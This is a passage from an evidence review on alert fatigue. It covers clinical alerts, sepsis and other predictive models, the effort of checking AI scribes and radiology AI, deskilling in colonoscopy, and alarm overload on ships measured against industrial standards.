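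An override rate does not measure how many overrides were mistakes. A doctor told Khan and Schnipper that opioids cause itching, which somebody long ago entered as an allergy, so an allergy alert now appears at every opioid order. Overriding that alert is the right decision every time. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2 per cent to over 90 per cent across studies. The studies must therefore differ in their alerts, their definition of "inappropriate", or both.

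A system can be useful even when staff override nearly all its alerts. In the Canadian example, staff did not override about 17,000 alerts, or 2 per cent of the total. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a US government evidence review, found moderately strong evidence that ordering systems with medication alerts are associated with fewer medication errors, despite high override rates.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to 2013 to study why clinicians override alerts. These clinicians were not hospital staff, but their record system came from Epic, which many hospitals also use. They received about 1.27 million reminders, for example to give a vaccine, and 326,203 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19 per cent of the reminders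 and almost none of the drug alerts.

The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30 per cent for each additional reminder per visit. If a clinician who gets three reminders per visit accepts 20 per cent of them, one who gets four would accept 14 per cent, and one who gets five about 10 per cent. They would accept 0.6, 0.56 and 0.49 reminders per visit respectively, so more reminders would lead to slightly less of the recommended care. However, the figures compare different clinicians, so they do not prove that adding a reminder to one clinician's screen would have this effect.

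Each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that a clinician had already seen for the same patient that year was also associated with a 10 per cent fall in acceptance. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Acceptance of six new reminders did not decline in the months after launch, although a decline would be expected if clinicians simply got used to them. However, Ancker and colleagues cite an older study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks. Doctors may have lost interest because those alerts served research more than the patient they were seeing.

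Doctors can be much more likely to accept alerts that give them new information. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* describes alerts that appeared when a doctor prescribed certain painkillers to a patient whose genes slow the breakdown of those drugs. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63 per cent), and those treating hospital inpatients accepted 86 per cent. Acceptance stayed between 60 and 66 per cent every year from 2020 to 2024. Doctors accepted only 40 per cent of alerts when the patient had taken such painkillers before, probably because they thought they already knew how the patient would react.

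Hospitals have reasons to keep alerts that staff mostly override. In interviews by Khan and Schnipper at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, members of the committees that approve alerts described a strong preference for too many alerts over too few. Some feared that without an alert a doctor would miss something and an inspector would blame the hospital. An information systems specialist considered an alert very good if staff accepted it even 20 per cent of the time, and admitted that the hospital had fallen behind on reviewing old ones. Only 22 people took part, and they were probably more interested in alerts than their colleagues, since only four of the about 444 clinicians the researchers first emailed agreed to be interviewed.

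Researchers do not agree on when a high override rate amounts to alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. They recommend measuring a lasting fall in appropriate responses from a known starting level. By that standard, a ward where staff have overridden 95 per cent of alerts since the alerts were introduced may have a badly designed system but no alert fatigue.

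### Predictive models

Epic's sepsis model, which calculates a risk score from data in the patient's record, became a well-known example of a predictive model that staff could not rely on. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre in 2018 and 2019.

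At the threshold examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18 per cent of the total. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, of which the model flagged 843 and missed 1,709. Its positive predictive value was 12 per cent, so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Only 183 of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged had not received antibiotics in time, so about one alert in 38 could have prompted earlier treatment.

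Those results are for the original version. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic was overhauling the model and would recommend that each hospital train it on its own patients' records before using it. One hospital's results with the new version would therefore be a poor guide to another's, so each hospital has to measure its own.

Hospital doctors whom Khan and Schnipper interviewed between September 2023 and March 2024 rarely found sepsis alerts accurate or informative, and one doubted ever having caught a new case because of one. The doctors said they would tolerate false alerts about something as serious as sepsis, so their complaint was partly that the alerts told them what they already knew. It is unclear from the interviews whether the alerts came from a trained model or from fixed rules.

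Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, sees more promise. In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), he said that a model can detect a pattern before any single reading is alarming. He gave the example of a heart rate that rises from 87 to 92, 107 and 125 over six hours. An ordinary monitor might sound only at 125, but a model could combine the rise with a borderline fever, a nurse's note about vomiting and an old wound infection. Goettl also worries that developers who do not consult nurses will build tools that add to their work. He gave no figures on how often such models help.

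A score that combines several vital signs can require much less attention than separate alarms for each. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Continuously Monitored Vital Signs, Clinical Deterioration*, researchers used such an index to follow 1,529 patients on general wards. It reached the alarm level in 0.5 per cent of recorded minutes, or about six minutes per patient per day. Ward patients are much less sick than those in intensive care, which partly explains the difference from the monitor counts. An index that rarely alarms is useful only if it still identifies patients like the 68 who went on to intensive care or emergency surgery, or who died.

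Counts of model alerts also depend heavily on the counting rule. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* (2026) divides each stay into eight-hour blocks and counts one alert if the score reaches the threshold at any point in a block, so it counts at most three alerts per bed per day. If a hospital's software repeated the alert every 15 minutes while the score stayed high, a nurse could receive 32 alerts in one block, which the study would count as one.

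The US government's health technology office reported that 71 per cent of non-federal hospitals used predictive AI connected to their electronic records in 2024, up from 66 per cent in 2023. In that figure, a hospital that uses one model to predict missed appointments counts the same as a hospital with ten models that all send alerts to the same nurses.

### What staff say about alerts

Interviews can show what staff were thinking when they responded to alerts, which override rates and response times don't record, though the samples are small and people who volunteer to discuss alerts may dislike them more than most. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews with 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites about alerts in their record systems. The doctors said they sometimes did not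 notice an alert at all. Sometimes they recognised it by its title or colour and dismissed it without reading it, which one compared to "whack-a-mole". At other times they read the alert and had to work hard to understand it.

Many doctors did not feel tired by the alerts that they dismissed on sight. This complicates the use of override rates to measure alert fatigue, because the alerts that doctors override most often may be the least tiring, while an alert that a doctor accepts after puzzling over it for two minutes counts as a success. Some doctors paid more attention for a while after making a mistake, but the change did not last. Others said that nobody had taught them how to respond. Several of the more senior doctors found alerts less tiring than they had as beginners, because they could judge more quickly which ones mattered.

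Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 intensive care nurses at a hospital in Hangzhou, China, for *Digital Gaze and Vicarious Trauma Among Intensive Care Unit Nurses*. The nurses said they kept part of their attention on the monitor even while washing or turning a patient, and that alarms repeatedly interrupted procedures and note-taking. They also felt that the screen exposed them to judgement, because doctors at the bedside could see a patient's blood pressure swing and might blame the nurse. One nurse described having great responsibility but little power over the outcome. This resembles the finding that control-room operators suffer more stress when they cannot control the process they watch.

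Some of the Hangzhou nurses kept hearing alarms after they left the hospital. Intensive care nurses also work nights and watch patients die, so it is hard to tell from interviews how much of their strain comes from alarms.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, interviewed 27 intensive care nurses in southwest China and concluded that cognitive overload directly triggers alarm fatigue. They had organised their analysis around a theory in which overload is the cause, so the interviews illustrate that explanation more than they test it, but they are still useful for showing how nurses respond to alarms. New nurses either failed to notice alarms or stopped what they were doing for every one, while experienced nurses could often tell from the tone which device was sounding and whether it could wait. But one nurse admitted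 silencing a familiar alarm without checking the patient, and another recalled a colleague who missed a drop in a patient's blood pressure because the alarm was off and her back was turned.

In a 2024 survey of 92 intensive care staff in São Paulo, 84.8 per cent of nurses and 69.5 per cent of nursing technicians said that frequent false alarms reduced attention or response. *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units* also reports that about 18 per cent of each group had experienced an adverse event related to an alarm. That percentage covers any event they remembered from their work, so it cannot be converted into a rate per shift or per alarm.

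Wearable monitors are bringing continuous alerts to wards that used to have few. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (Shaw, Shaw and Janes, 2026) reviewed 67 studies of patches, watches and similar devices. The devices consistently helped staff recognise deterioration earlier but also brought alarm overload, and their effects on length of stay and transfers to intensive care were mixed. The reviewers did not grade the studies' quality, so some of these findings may rest on weak studies.

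Wearables could also save a lot of work. A nurse takes about five minutes to measure and record one patient's vital signs, usually every four to six hours. On a 30-bed ward with rounds every four hours, that takes 15 hours of nursing time a day. Wearables cannot free all of that time, and some nurses recorded the same readings twice, once on paper or in the patient record and once through the device. A ward could still benefit overall, even if its nurses dislike the alerts.

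### Several tools, one clinician

Researchers know fairly well how often a particular monitor sounds or message appears, but very little about the total number of alerts that reach one person. Khan and Schnipper found few, if any, recent studies of the cumulative effect of interrupting alerts on hospital staff, and those alerts are only part of what a clinician receives. Studies of several predictive models sending alerts to the same nurse or doctor are even rarer.

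Adding existing counts together does not show how many alerts one person receives. The 187 daily audible alarms per bed in San Francisco and the 100 daily record alerts per critical care patient at another hospital add up to 287, but they do not all go to the same person. The alarms go mostly to nurses, while the record alerts are divided among doctors, nurses and pharmacists. In the Canadian hospital system, pharmacists saw the largest share of the medication alerts. A patient's alerts are also split between shifts, and a nurse's own total includes alerts for her other patients and alarms she overhears from neighbouring beds.

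The Swedish figure of 10 to 18 alarms per nurse per hour is a department-wide average, because the researchers did not track what each nurse heard. A record system can log who dismissed a message and when, but a monitor cannot record which nurses were close enough to hear an alarm. To measure the combined load, a hospital would have to match the logs from both systems to staff locations and assignments, and include alerts sent to phones and alerts from separate predictive tools.

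Before Brigham and Women's launches a new alert, it runs the alert silently for a few weeks, sometimes up to a month, to see how often it would appear. However, this tests each alert on its own.

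## Does checking AI output save clinicians effort or add to it?

Clinicians have to decide whether to act on an alert, but when AI gives them finished work, such as a reading of a scan, a draft note or a summary of a patient's record, they have to check it first. Whether the AI saves effort depends largely on how long checking takes compared with doing the job unaided.

Suppose a doctor needs five minutes to write a note (*D*). Reading an AI draft takes one minute (*R*) and checking it takes another (*C*). In 30 per cent of drafts (*e*), the doctor finds something wrong and spends two minutes fixing it (*F*). The draft saves time if:

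$$R + C + eF < D$$

With AI, the note takes the doctor 2.6 minutes, including one minute of checking, which saves nearly half the time. If checking took four minutes, the total would be 5.6 minutes and writing the note without AI would be faster.

How long checking takes depends on what the checker already knows. A doctor who has just seen the patient can check a draft from memory. A nurse who receives a summary of an operation she did not attend can check it only against the surgeon's notes, and if she reads all of them, the summary has saved her no time. A radiologist who wants to be sure that software has not missed a tumour must search the whole image, which is most of the work of reading it. Omissions, such as a missing allergy, are harder to find than errors like a wrong dose, because nothing in the draft shows that something is missing.

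The clinician can also skip the check, which cuts their time to one minute per note and usually does no harm. Fluent writing probably makes skipping more tempting, as Hallsworth argued, because an AI draft reads equally well whether it is right or wrong, whereas a hurried colleague's note often looks hurried. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats this as a plausible concern that the studies it covers did not test directly. The best experiments on automation bias in medicine used images rather than text.

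### Wrong suggestions in radiology

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

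A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested the effect of false alarms. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst), once with AI marks and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Falsely marked brain scans rated normal, read without AI | Falsely marked brain scans rated normal, read with AI |
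|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but with mammograms even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. One possible reason for the difference is that a mark on a scan shows the reader exactly what to inspect, while a suggested category doesn't. The brain-scan figures are less certain, since each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

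The mammogram figures probably overstate the harm because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones, not with unaided reading, so part of the gap is the benefit of a correct suggestion. The suggestions were also wrong in 30 per cent of the later cases, a high rate for a commercial product. If 5 per cent were wrong and inexperienced readers followed them just as often, the readers' overall accuracy would be about 77 per cent, compared with 62 per cent at the experiment's error rate. But readers who see fewer errors may also check less, as people did with more trustworthy alarms in Schuler's pooled studies.

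Training in the specific task may protect people from misleading AI output more than general seniority does. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, misleading estimates nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage trainees on malignant cases. Trainees who had completed a dedicated period in breast imaging were about as accurate whether the estimates were right or wrong. However, the early-stage trainees chose the right BI-RADS category for only 44 per cent of malignant cases even when the AI was right, so lack of skill explains part of their poor performance.

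### More work in the clinic, less in screening

A radiologist who rejects an AI's wrong suggestions still has to spend time on them. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026), a review of 21 studies, describes a 2024 study at a German hospital that introduced AI to find suspicious areas on prostate MRI scans. Reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes, apparently because of the complex cases, and the radiologists' NASA-TLX workload scores did not change significantly. The radiologists still had to read the whole scan and also had to consider the AI's marks.

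For *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout* (2024), Liu, Ding and colleagues surveyed 6,726 radiologists at 1,143 Chinese hospitals in 2023. After weighting the answers to make regular AI users and other radiologists more comparable, they found burnout in 40.9 per cent of the regular users and 38.6 per cent of the others. The odds of burnout were also higher among radiologists who used AI more often, which is consistent with AI contributing to burnout.

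The survey cannot show that using AI caused burnout, because Liu and colleagues questioned everyone only once. They acknowledge that burnt-out radiologists may turn to AI for help. Radiologists with the heaviest workloads may also be the most likely to have AI, since 79 per cent of regular users worked in the larger, tertiary hospitals, compared with 44 per cent of the others. Weighting the two groups to make them more comparable cut the gap in burnout from 5.6 percentage points to 2.3, so differences between the groups explain more than half of it. Even after weighting, the AI users read slightly more images a day (120 against 112) and worked longer weeks (44 hours against 42), which could explain some of the remaining gap.

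Screening is a more promising use because most of the images are normal. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which AI shortened reading times for normal chest X-rays and lengthened them for abnormal ones. According to *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, AI can replace one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram in many European programmes, sort examinations by risk, or advise a radiologist during the reading.

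The MASAI trial in Sweden used AI both to sort examinations and to advise radiologists. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every examination. With AI, software gave each examination a risk score, and two radiologists read only those with the highest scores, while one read the rest. Results published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 showed that this cut the number of readings by 44 per cent. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, with a similar rate of false alarms. Results published in *The Lancet* in 2026 showed no increase in cancers that appeared between screening rounds (1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without).

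This is much stronger evidence than the survey, but it measures the number of readings, not how tiring each one was. The AI group needed fewer readings because the software decided which examinations needed a second reader, and most did not get one. The radiologists may have had a harder mix of cases, and *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* warns that sorting by risk can shift a reader's threshold without the reader noticing. A radiologist who reads alone also has no colleague to catch a mistake. The trial's detection rates suggest that this did no harm overall, at least in a well-run programme.

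### Draft notes

An AI scribe records a clinician's conversation with a patient and drafts the note. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, that randomly assigned 238 doctors to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla, or their usual way of taking notes. Over two months, Nabla reduced the time doctors spent writing notes by 9.5 per cent relative to the comparison group, while DAX made no significant difference. HealthDay's *Background AI scribe can help doctors during patient visits* reports that doctors with Nabla cut their time per note by 41 seconds and those without a scribe by 18. The 23-second difference would save a doctor who sees 20 patients a day less than eight minutes a day.

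Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits, which limited how much time the scribes could save. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), clinicians in Wisconsin used the scribe Abridge for a median of 71 per cent of their notes. The 66 clinicians received it in three waves, in random order, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. Abridge saved about 20 minutes of note-writing in an eight-hour day. The apparent reduction in work outside working hours was no longer significant once the researchers removed some extreme values.

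A larger study without random assignment found a similar saving. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports that 1,809 clinicians who adopted AI scribes at five US institutions spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours than expected from the trend among colleagues who did not. But hospitals can fill the saved time with more visits. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a multisite study in which modest time savings coincided with a modest increase in weekly visits.

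Clinicians' reported strain fell more clearly than their note-writing time. In Wisconsin, 35.4 per cent of clinicians with the scribe had high work exhaustion, compared with 56.1 per cent of those without it. In Los Angeles, reported task load fell by 39.9 points with DAX and 31.7 with Nabla, although the margin of error for Nabla just included zero. Gong and colleagues treat these as points out of 100, but the scale ran from 0 to 400, so the DAX result equals about 10 points out of 100, roughly the smallest change they consider meaningful. Doctors in both trials knew whether they had a scribe, and the Wisconsin trial admitted only clinicians willing to use one, so enthusiasm for the scribe may have improved the scores.

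Even so, the relief is plausible. Not having to type while listening can make a visit less tiring for a doctor, even if the note isn't much quicker to finish. In Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, the health system's chief health information officer, Rebecca Mishuris, said the modest time savings were unlikely to explain all of the change in burnout. In interviews after the Wisconsin trial, clinicians described paying more attention to the patient, though the researchers interviewed only ten of them.

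None of the 21 studies that Gong and colleagues reviewed measured the effort of checking with a validated instrument. Scribes may replace some of the effort of writing with the effort of reviewing, and a general workload score would show only the net change. In the pooled studies, the odds of burnout were about half as high with scribes, but Gong and colleagues calculate that the effect in a new clinic could plausibly range from a large reduction in those odds to an increase.

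### Errors in the notes

Doctors in the Los Angeles trial reported that the AI scribes made clinically significant errors "occasionally", the middle of a five-point scale. According to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a scribe can leave out details, attribute a statement to the wrong person or invent content. Omissions and misattributions can be hard to spot in a fluent paragraph, especially at the end of a clinic, when the doctor may confuse one patient's story with another's.

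The most direct test of note quality comes from the US Veterans Health Administration. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that researchers gave recordings of five standardised primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, and 30 raters graded the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The clinicians' notes scored higher for all five visits. The largest gap was 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026).

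The test put the AI at a disadvantage in some ways. According to NEJM Clinician, two of the recordings had accented speech, one had background noise, and in another both the patient and the clinician wore masks. The clinicians also worked from a recording with no patients waiting, so their notes may have been better than those they would write in a busy clinic. But accents, noise and masks are common in clinics, and the raters graded the drafts as a doctor would receive them.

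In the Wisconsin trial, AI-assisted notes did much better, averaging 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy over a sample of 7,966 notes. However, a language model graded the notes, and it might overlook the same kinds of error as the scribe. Afshar and Baumann also warn that the vendor can update the scribe without telling the hospital. For example, a doctor who has learned to double-check drug doses may not know that the latest version makes a different mistake.

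Whether an AI scribe saves effort also depends on what it replaces. In a comparison over 710 emergency visits, described in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, doctors typed more of the note themselves and spent longer on notes with Abridge than with human scribes. Hospitals still have a financial reason to switch. The Wisconsin health system has cut the number of clinicians who use remote scribes from 250 to 35 and reduced the cost by $4.4 million, so some clinicians who gave up a scribe may now do more checking while the hospital keeps the savings.

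Results look better elsewhere in emergency medicine. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, which covers 14 emergency departments in one health system, reports that staff finished notes 3.4 hours earlier for admitted patients and 6 hours earlier for discharged ones. Earlier notes help the next clinician who needs them, but finishing time does not measure how much work a note took. Staff also had a new duty to review, edit and legally sign drafts that AI had helped write. Rebecca Andrews, a doctor quoted in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, thinks reviewing now takes up the time that scribes once saved.

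### What nurses have to check

Nurses often check AI output about events they did not see. At Children's Health in Dallas, an AI tool rewrites surgeons' notes as summaries for the nurses who receive the child in intensive care. *Pediatric nurses put AI-generated surgical handoffs to the test* (Hagland, 2026) reports that a team of nurses evaluated 117 summaries and rated the AI versions better than the surgeons' own on seven of nine qualities, including thoroughness, usefulness and consistency. The AI summaries spelled out abbreviations in plain English but took longer to read, and they were not always accurate or up to date.

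A nurse can judge whether a summary is clear and consistent by reading it, but she needs the chart or the surgeon to judge whether it is accurate and current. The AI did best on clarity and consistency, so a fluent text could win more trust than it deserves. Lindsey Patto, who presented the work at a nursing conference, said that some passages made nurses stop and ask whether the surgeon had really meant that. These pauses are a good safeguard, but they take up some of the time that a clearer summary saves. The team did not report how long nurses spent checking or whether the children did any better.

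In August 2026 Black Book Research, a market research firm, polled 202 US nurses about AI at work. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports that 63 per cent said AI had added tasks without removing old ones, and 55 per cent said they spent more time checking or correcting AI output. Fifty-seven per cent had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions.

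These answers cover all kinds of AI, including staffing programs and risk alerts, so they cannot be compared with the results of the scribe trials. The poll also did not time any work, and nurses may notice a new checking task more readily than an old task that has become shorter. With 202 people, each percentage could be off by about seven points even if Black Book had chosen the nurses at random, and TechTarget does not explain how Black Book chose them. Still, the complaints fit what the union nurses told Wells and Park about checking AI-written chart summaries and orders.

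Only 38 per cent of the nurses felt safe overriding the AI, and 33 per cent said they were less willing to report a near miss. If that is typical, a hospital that relies on staff reports to track its AI's errors will undercount them, and the people who could improve the software will receive fewer corrections.

### Skill without the AI

If skill fades without use, as Bainbridge warned, clinicians will also get worse at checking. *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses a 2025 study of experienced endoscopists in Poland who began using AI that marks suspected polyps during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared only procedures done without the AI, before and after its introduction. The share in which the endoscopist found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

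That is a large fall, but the study was observational, and other changes between the two periods could have caused it. Critics pointed out that the centres did many more colonoscopies after introducing AI, so tired or hurried endoscopists might have missed more. The patients may also have differed.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted the procedures in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

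| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced group improved significantly with AI, and neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish result might be temporary. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Hospitals will mostly resemble the Polish case, since few plan to remove the software, but it can still fail or be unavailable in one room.

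The Norwegian trial does not rule out a loss of skill. The inexperienced endoscopists had about 17 months of learning between the first and last phases, and their ordinary progress could have hidden some loss of skill from using the AI. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed could plausibly have been anywhere from a fifth lower than before to a third higher. Among all 13 endoscopists, six found polyps less often at the end than at the start.

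### Which tasks became easier

The best evidence that AI saves clinicians effort comes from breast screening, because AI eliminated entire readings of mammograms. AI note-writing has saved doctors a little time and reduced their strain by more, though the evidence on strain is less certain. Checking a note usually takes little effort because the doctor was in the room. The benefit is smaller for doctors who previously had a human scribe.

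Prostate MRI became slower because the AI gave clinicians more to inspect without removing any of their existing work. AI probably added effort in colonoscopy too. In the Norwegian trial, endoscopists spent longer examining the bowel when they used AI, but the experienced ones found no more polyps. The extra time may be worthwhile for inexperienced endoscopists.

AI handoff summaries should save nurses effort when the surgeon's notes are hard to follow and the summaries are reliable enough to need only spot checks. If each summary needs a full check against the record, the nurse has to read both instead of just the record.

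## What do supervisors in shipping, warehouses and freight transport face?

Ships' crews have an alarm problem much like the one in intensive care, and it is the best documented in logistics. Warehouse managers, remote vehicle assistants and dispatchers supervise newer software, some of it based on machine learning, but researchers have studied these supervisors far less. The evidence in logistics is mostly alarm counts, small surveys and leaked company documents, whereas medicine has randomised trials, response times measured from video, and patient records that can show whether an alert was right. Very few logistics studies examine what supervisors missed.

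### Alarms at sea

In January 2026, Lloyd's Register, a classification society that sets technical standards for ships and checks that they meet them, published its largest study of ship alarms. *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026) draws on more than 40 million alarm-related events from 11 ships over more than 2,000 days. It follows up *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, 2024), a study of watchkeepers, the officers on duty on the bridge and in the engine control room. The earlier study used interviews and questionnaires from 65 watchkeepers on 15 ships, and researchers spent up to 14 days on board some of the ships.

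Almost all of these alarms are conventional. Like a bedside monitor, the ship's automation system sounds one when a reading crosses a set limit.

Only some of the 40 million events are alarms. The events average 20,000 per ship per day over the 2,000 days, but even the ship with the most alarms averaged about 2,600 alarms a day. The rest are probably other log entries, such as an alarm clearing or an engineer acknowledging it.

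The figure of 2,600 alarms a day is an average for one cruise ship, and its peaks were much higher. *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch, 2025), a conference paper on the same project, describes a cruise ship that averaged about 2,500 alarms a day and peaked at about 22,500. Two others averaged about 1,850. The three ships came from different yards and were built nearly a decade apart, so one bad design is unlikely to be the cause.

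Many of a cruise ship's alarms have little to do with sailing it. On one ship, the spa pool's treatment plant and a system that adds chemicals to the water produced about 149,000 alarms in a year. An engineer told the researchers that the spa alarms sometimes sounded continuously for minutes, and that crew members took turns muting them.

The researchers chose ships with good safety records because any problems found there would probably exist on worse ships too. But they had no alarm data from container ships or bulk carriers, which carry most of the world's seaborne goods. The ships most relevant to logistics are two tankers, a roll-on/roll-off freight ship, an offshore supply vessel and four ferries that carry vehicles. Their alarm peaks were much lower than the cruise ships', but still too high by the standards that factories use.

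### The benchmark for a manageable rate

Those standards come from oil refineries, power stations and chemical plants, where operators ran into the same problem decades earlier. The main ones are the international standard IEC 62682 and the EEMUA 191 guide. Their limits are based on what a person can handle, because an operator has to notice each alarm, read it, work out what it means and respond. One alarm every ten minutes is usually acceptable for one operator, and two is about the most an operator can manage over the long run. An hour with more than 30 alarms should be rare. No ten-minute period should contain more than ten, and the ten most frequent alarms should make up no more than 5 per cent of the total.

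Fewer than half of the ships met the target of fewer than 30 alarms an hour, according to Professional Mariner's *New report details practical steps to reduce alarm overload*. Even a ship that met it could have an alarm about every two minutes, a rate well above the long-run average the standard recommends.

None of the 11 ships met the ten-minute limit. The quietest, a product tanker, had 21 alarms in its worst ten minutes, and the worst cruise ship had 4,691, or almost eight a second. Nobody can read alarms at that rate, so an engineer has to guess at the cause or silence them first. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues cite the investigation into the *Viking Sky*, a cruise ship that lost power off Norway in 2019. About 1,000 alarms sounded in the first ten seconds after the blackout, which made it harder for the crew to find the fault.

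The benchmark is based on a control room that is always staffed, but many modern ships leave the engine room unattended for part of the day, and the crew expects it to run quietly for hours at a time. On sea trials, the ship must demonstrate four to six hours of unattended running. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues took this to mean that about 95 per cent of such periods should be free of alarms. In practice, between 38 and 84 per cent contained at least one.

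The researchers also looked at the hours between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. on five of these ships.

| Ship | Nights with no alarm | Most alarms in ten minutes | Share of alarms from the ten most frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry for vehicles and passengers | 9% | 73 | 90% |
| Chemical tanker | 6% | 79 | 33% |
| Roll-on/roll-off freight ship | 17% | 282 | 17% |
| Offshore supply vessel | 70% | 52 | 36% |
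| Product tanker | 62% | 21 | 36% |
| Industrial benchmark | – | 10 or fewer | 5% or less |

Lloyd's Register reports that alarms interrupted about 63 per cent of rest periods on average. On three of the ships, at least one alarm sounded on 83 to 94 per cent of nights, compared with 30 per cent on the supply vessel and 38 per cent on the product tanker. The logs do not record whether anyone woke up. A night alarm normally goes to the engineer on duty, so the other engineers may have slept through it. For the duty engineer, though, one alarm can mean getting dressed, going down to the engine room and taking an hour to fall asleep again. That adds to mental fatigue the next day even when there are few alarms overall.

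### Noise on the bridge

A ship's bridge receives alarms from many separate systems. Researchers recorded them on two cruise ships of the same design, with modern equipment meant to coordinate alerts. On a calm overnight trip of almost 16 hours, they counted 352 alarms. The electronic chart produced 66, the radar 60 and the propulsion panel 59. Another 50 came from either the chart or the radar, but the officers acknowledged them too quickly for the observers to tell which. The machinery system sent 24 alarms to the bridge, most of them meant for the engine control room.

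Bridge alarms averaged 22 an hour and peaked at 56. They were most frequent near ports and in busy traffic lanes, where officers most needed to concentrate. Marine Link's *Alarm Fatigue Taskforce Established* (2024) reports that hourly bridge alarms in open sea rose 197 per cent over nearly two decades. NAFSGreen's *Alarms on ships must be rationalised to support crew welfare* puts the increase at 70 per cent in coastal waters and only 6 per cent in confined ones. The largest rise was therefore where officers have the most time to deal with alarms. The new figures appear to rest on recordings from two ships, so they may not describe the world fleet.

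Ship crews have underestimated how many alarms they get. During a passage of less than three hours through the Strait of Gibraltar, the bridge had 163 alarms, but the officers guessed 50 to 70. Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025) describes a cruise ship that averaged 105 alarms an hour, while its engineers estimated 22. People who dismiss alarms without taking them in probably don't remember them, so surveys that ask crews to estimate their alarms could badly understate the problem.

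During the Gibraltar passage, the officers navigated mainly by looking out of the windows, although most alarms came from the chart and radar displays. Navigating by sight was reasonable on a quiet night with good visibility, but in fog they would have had to rely on the displays.

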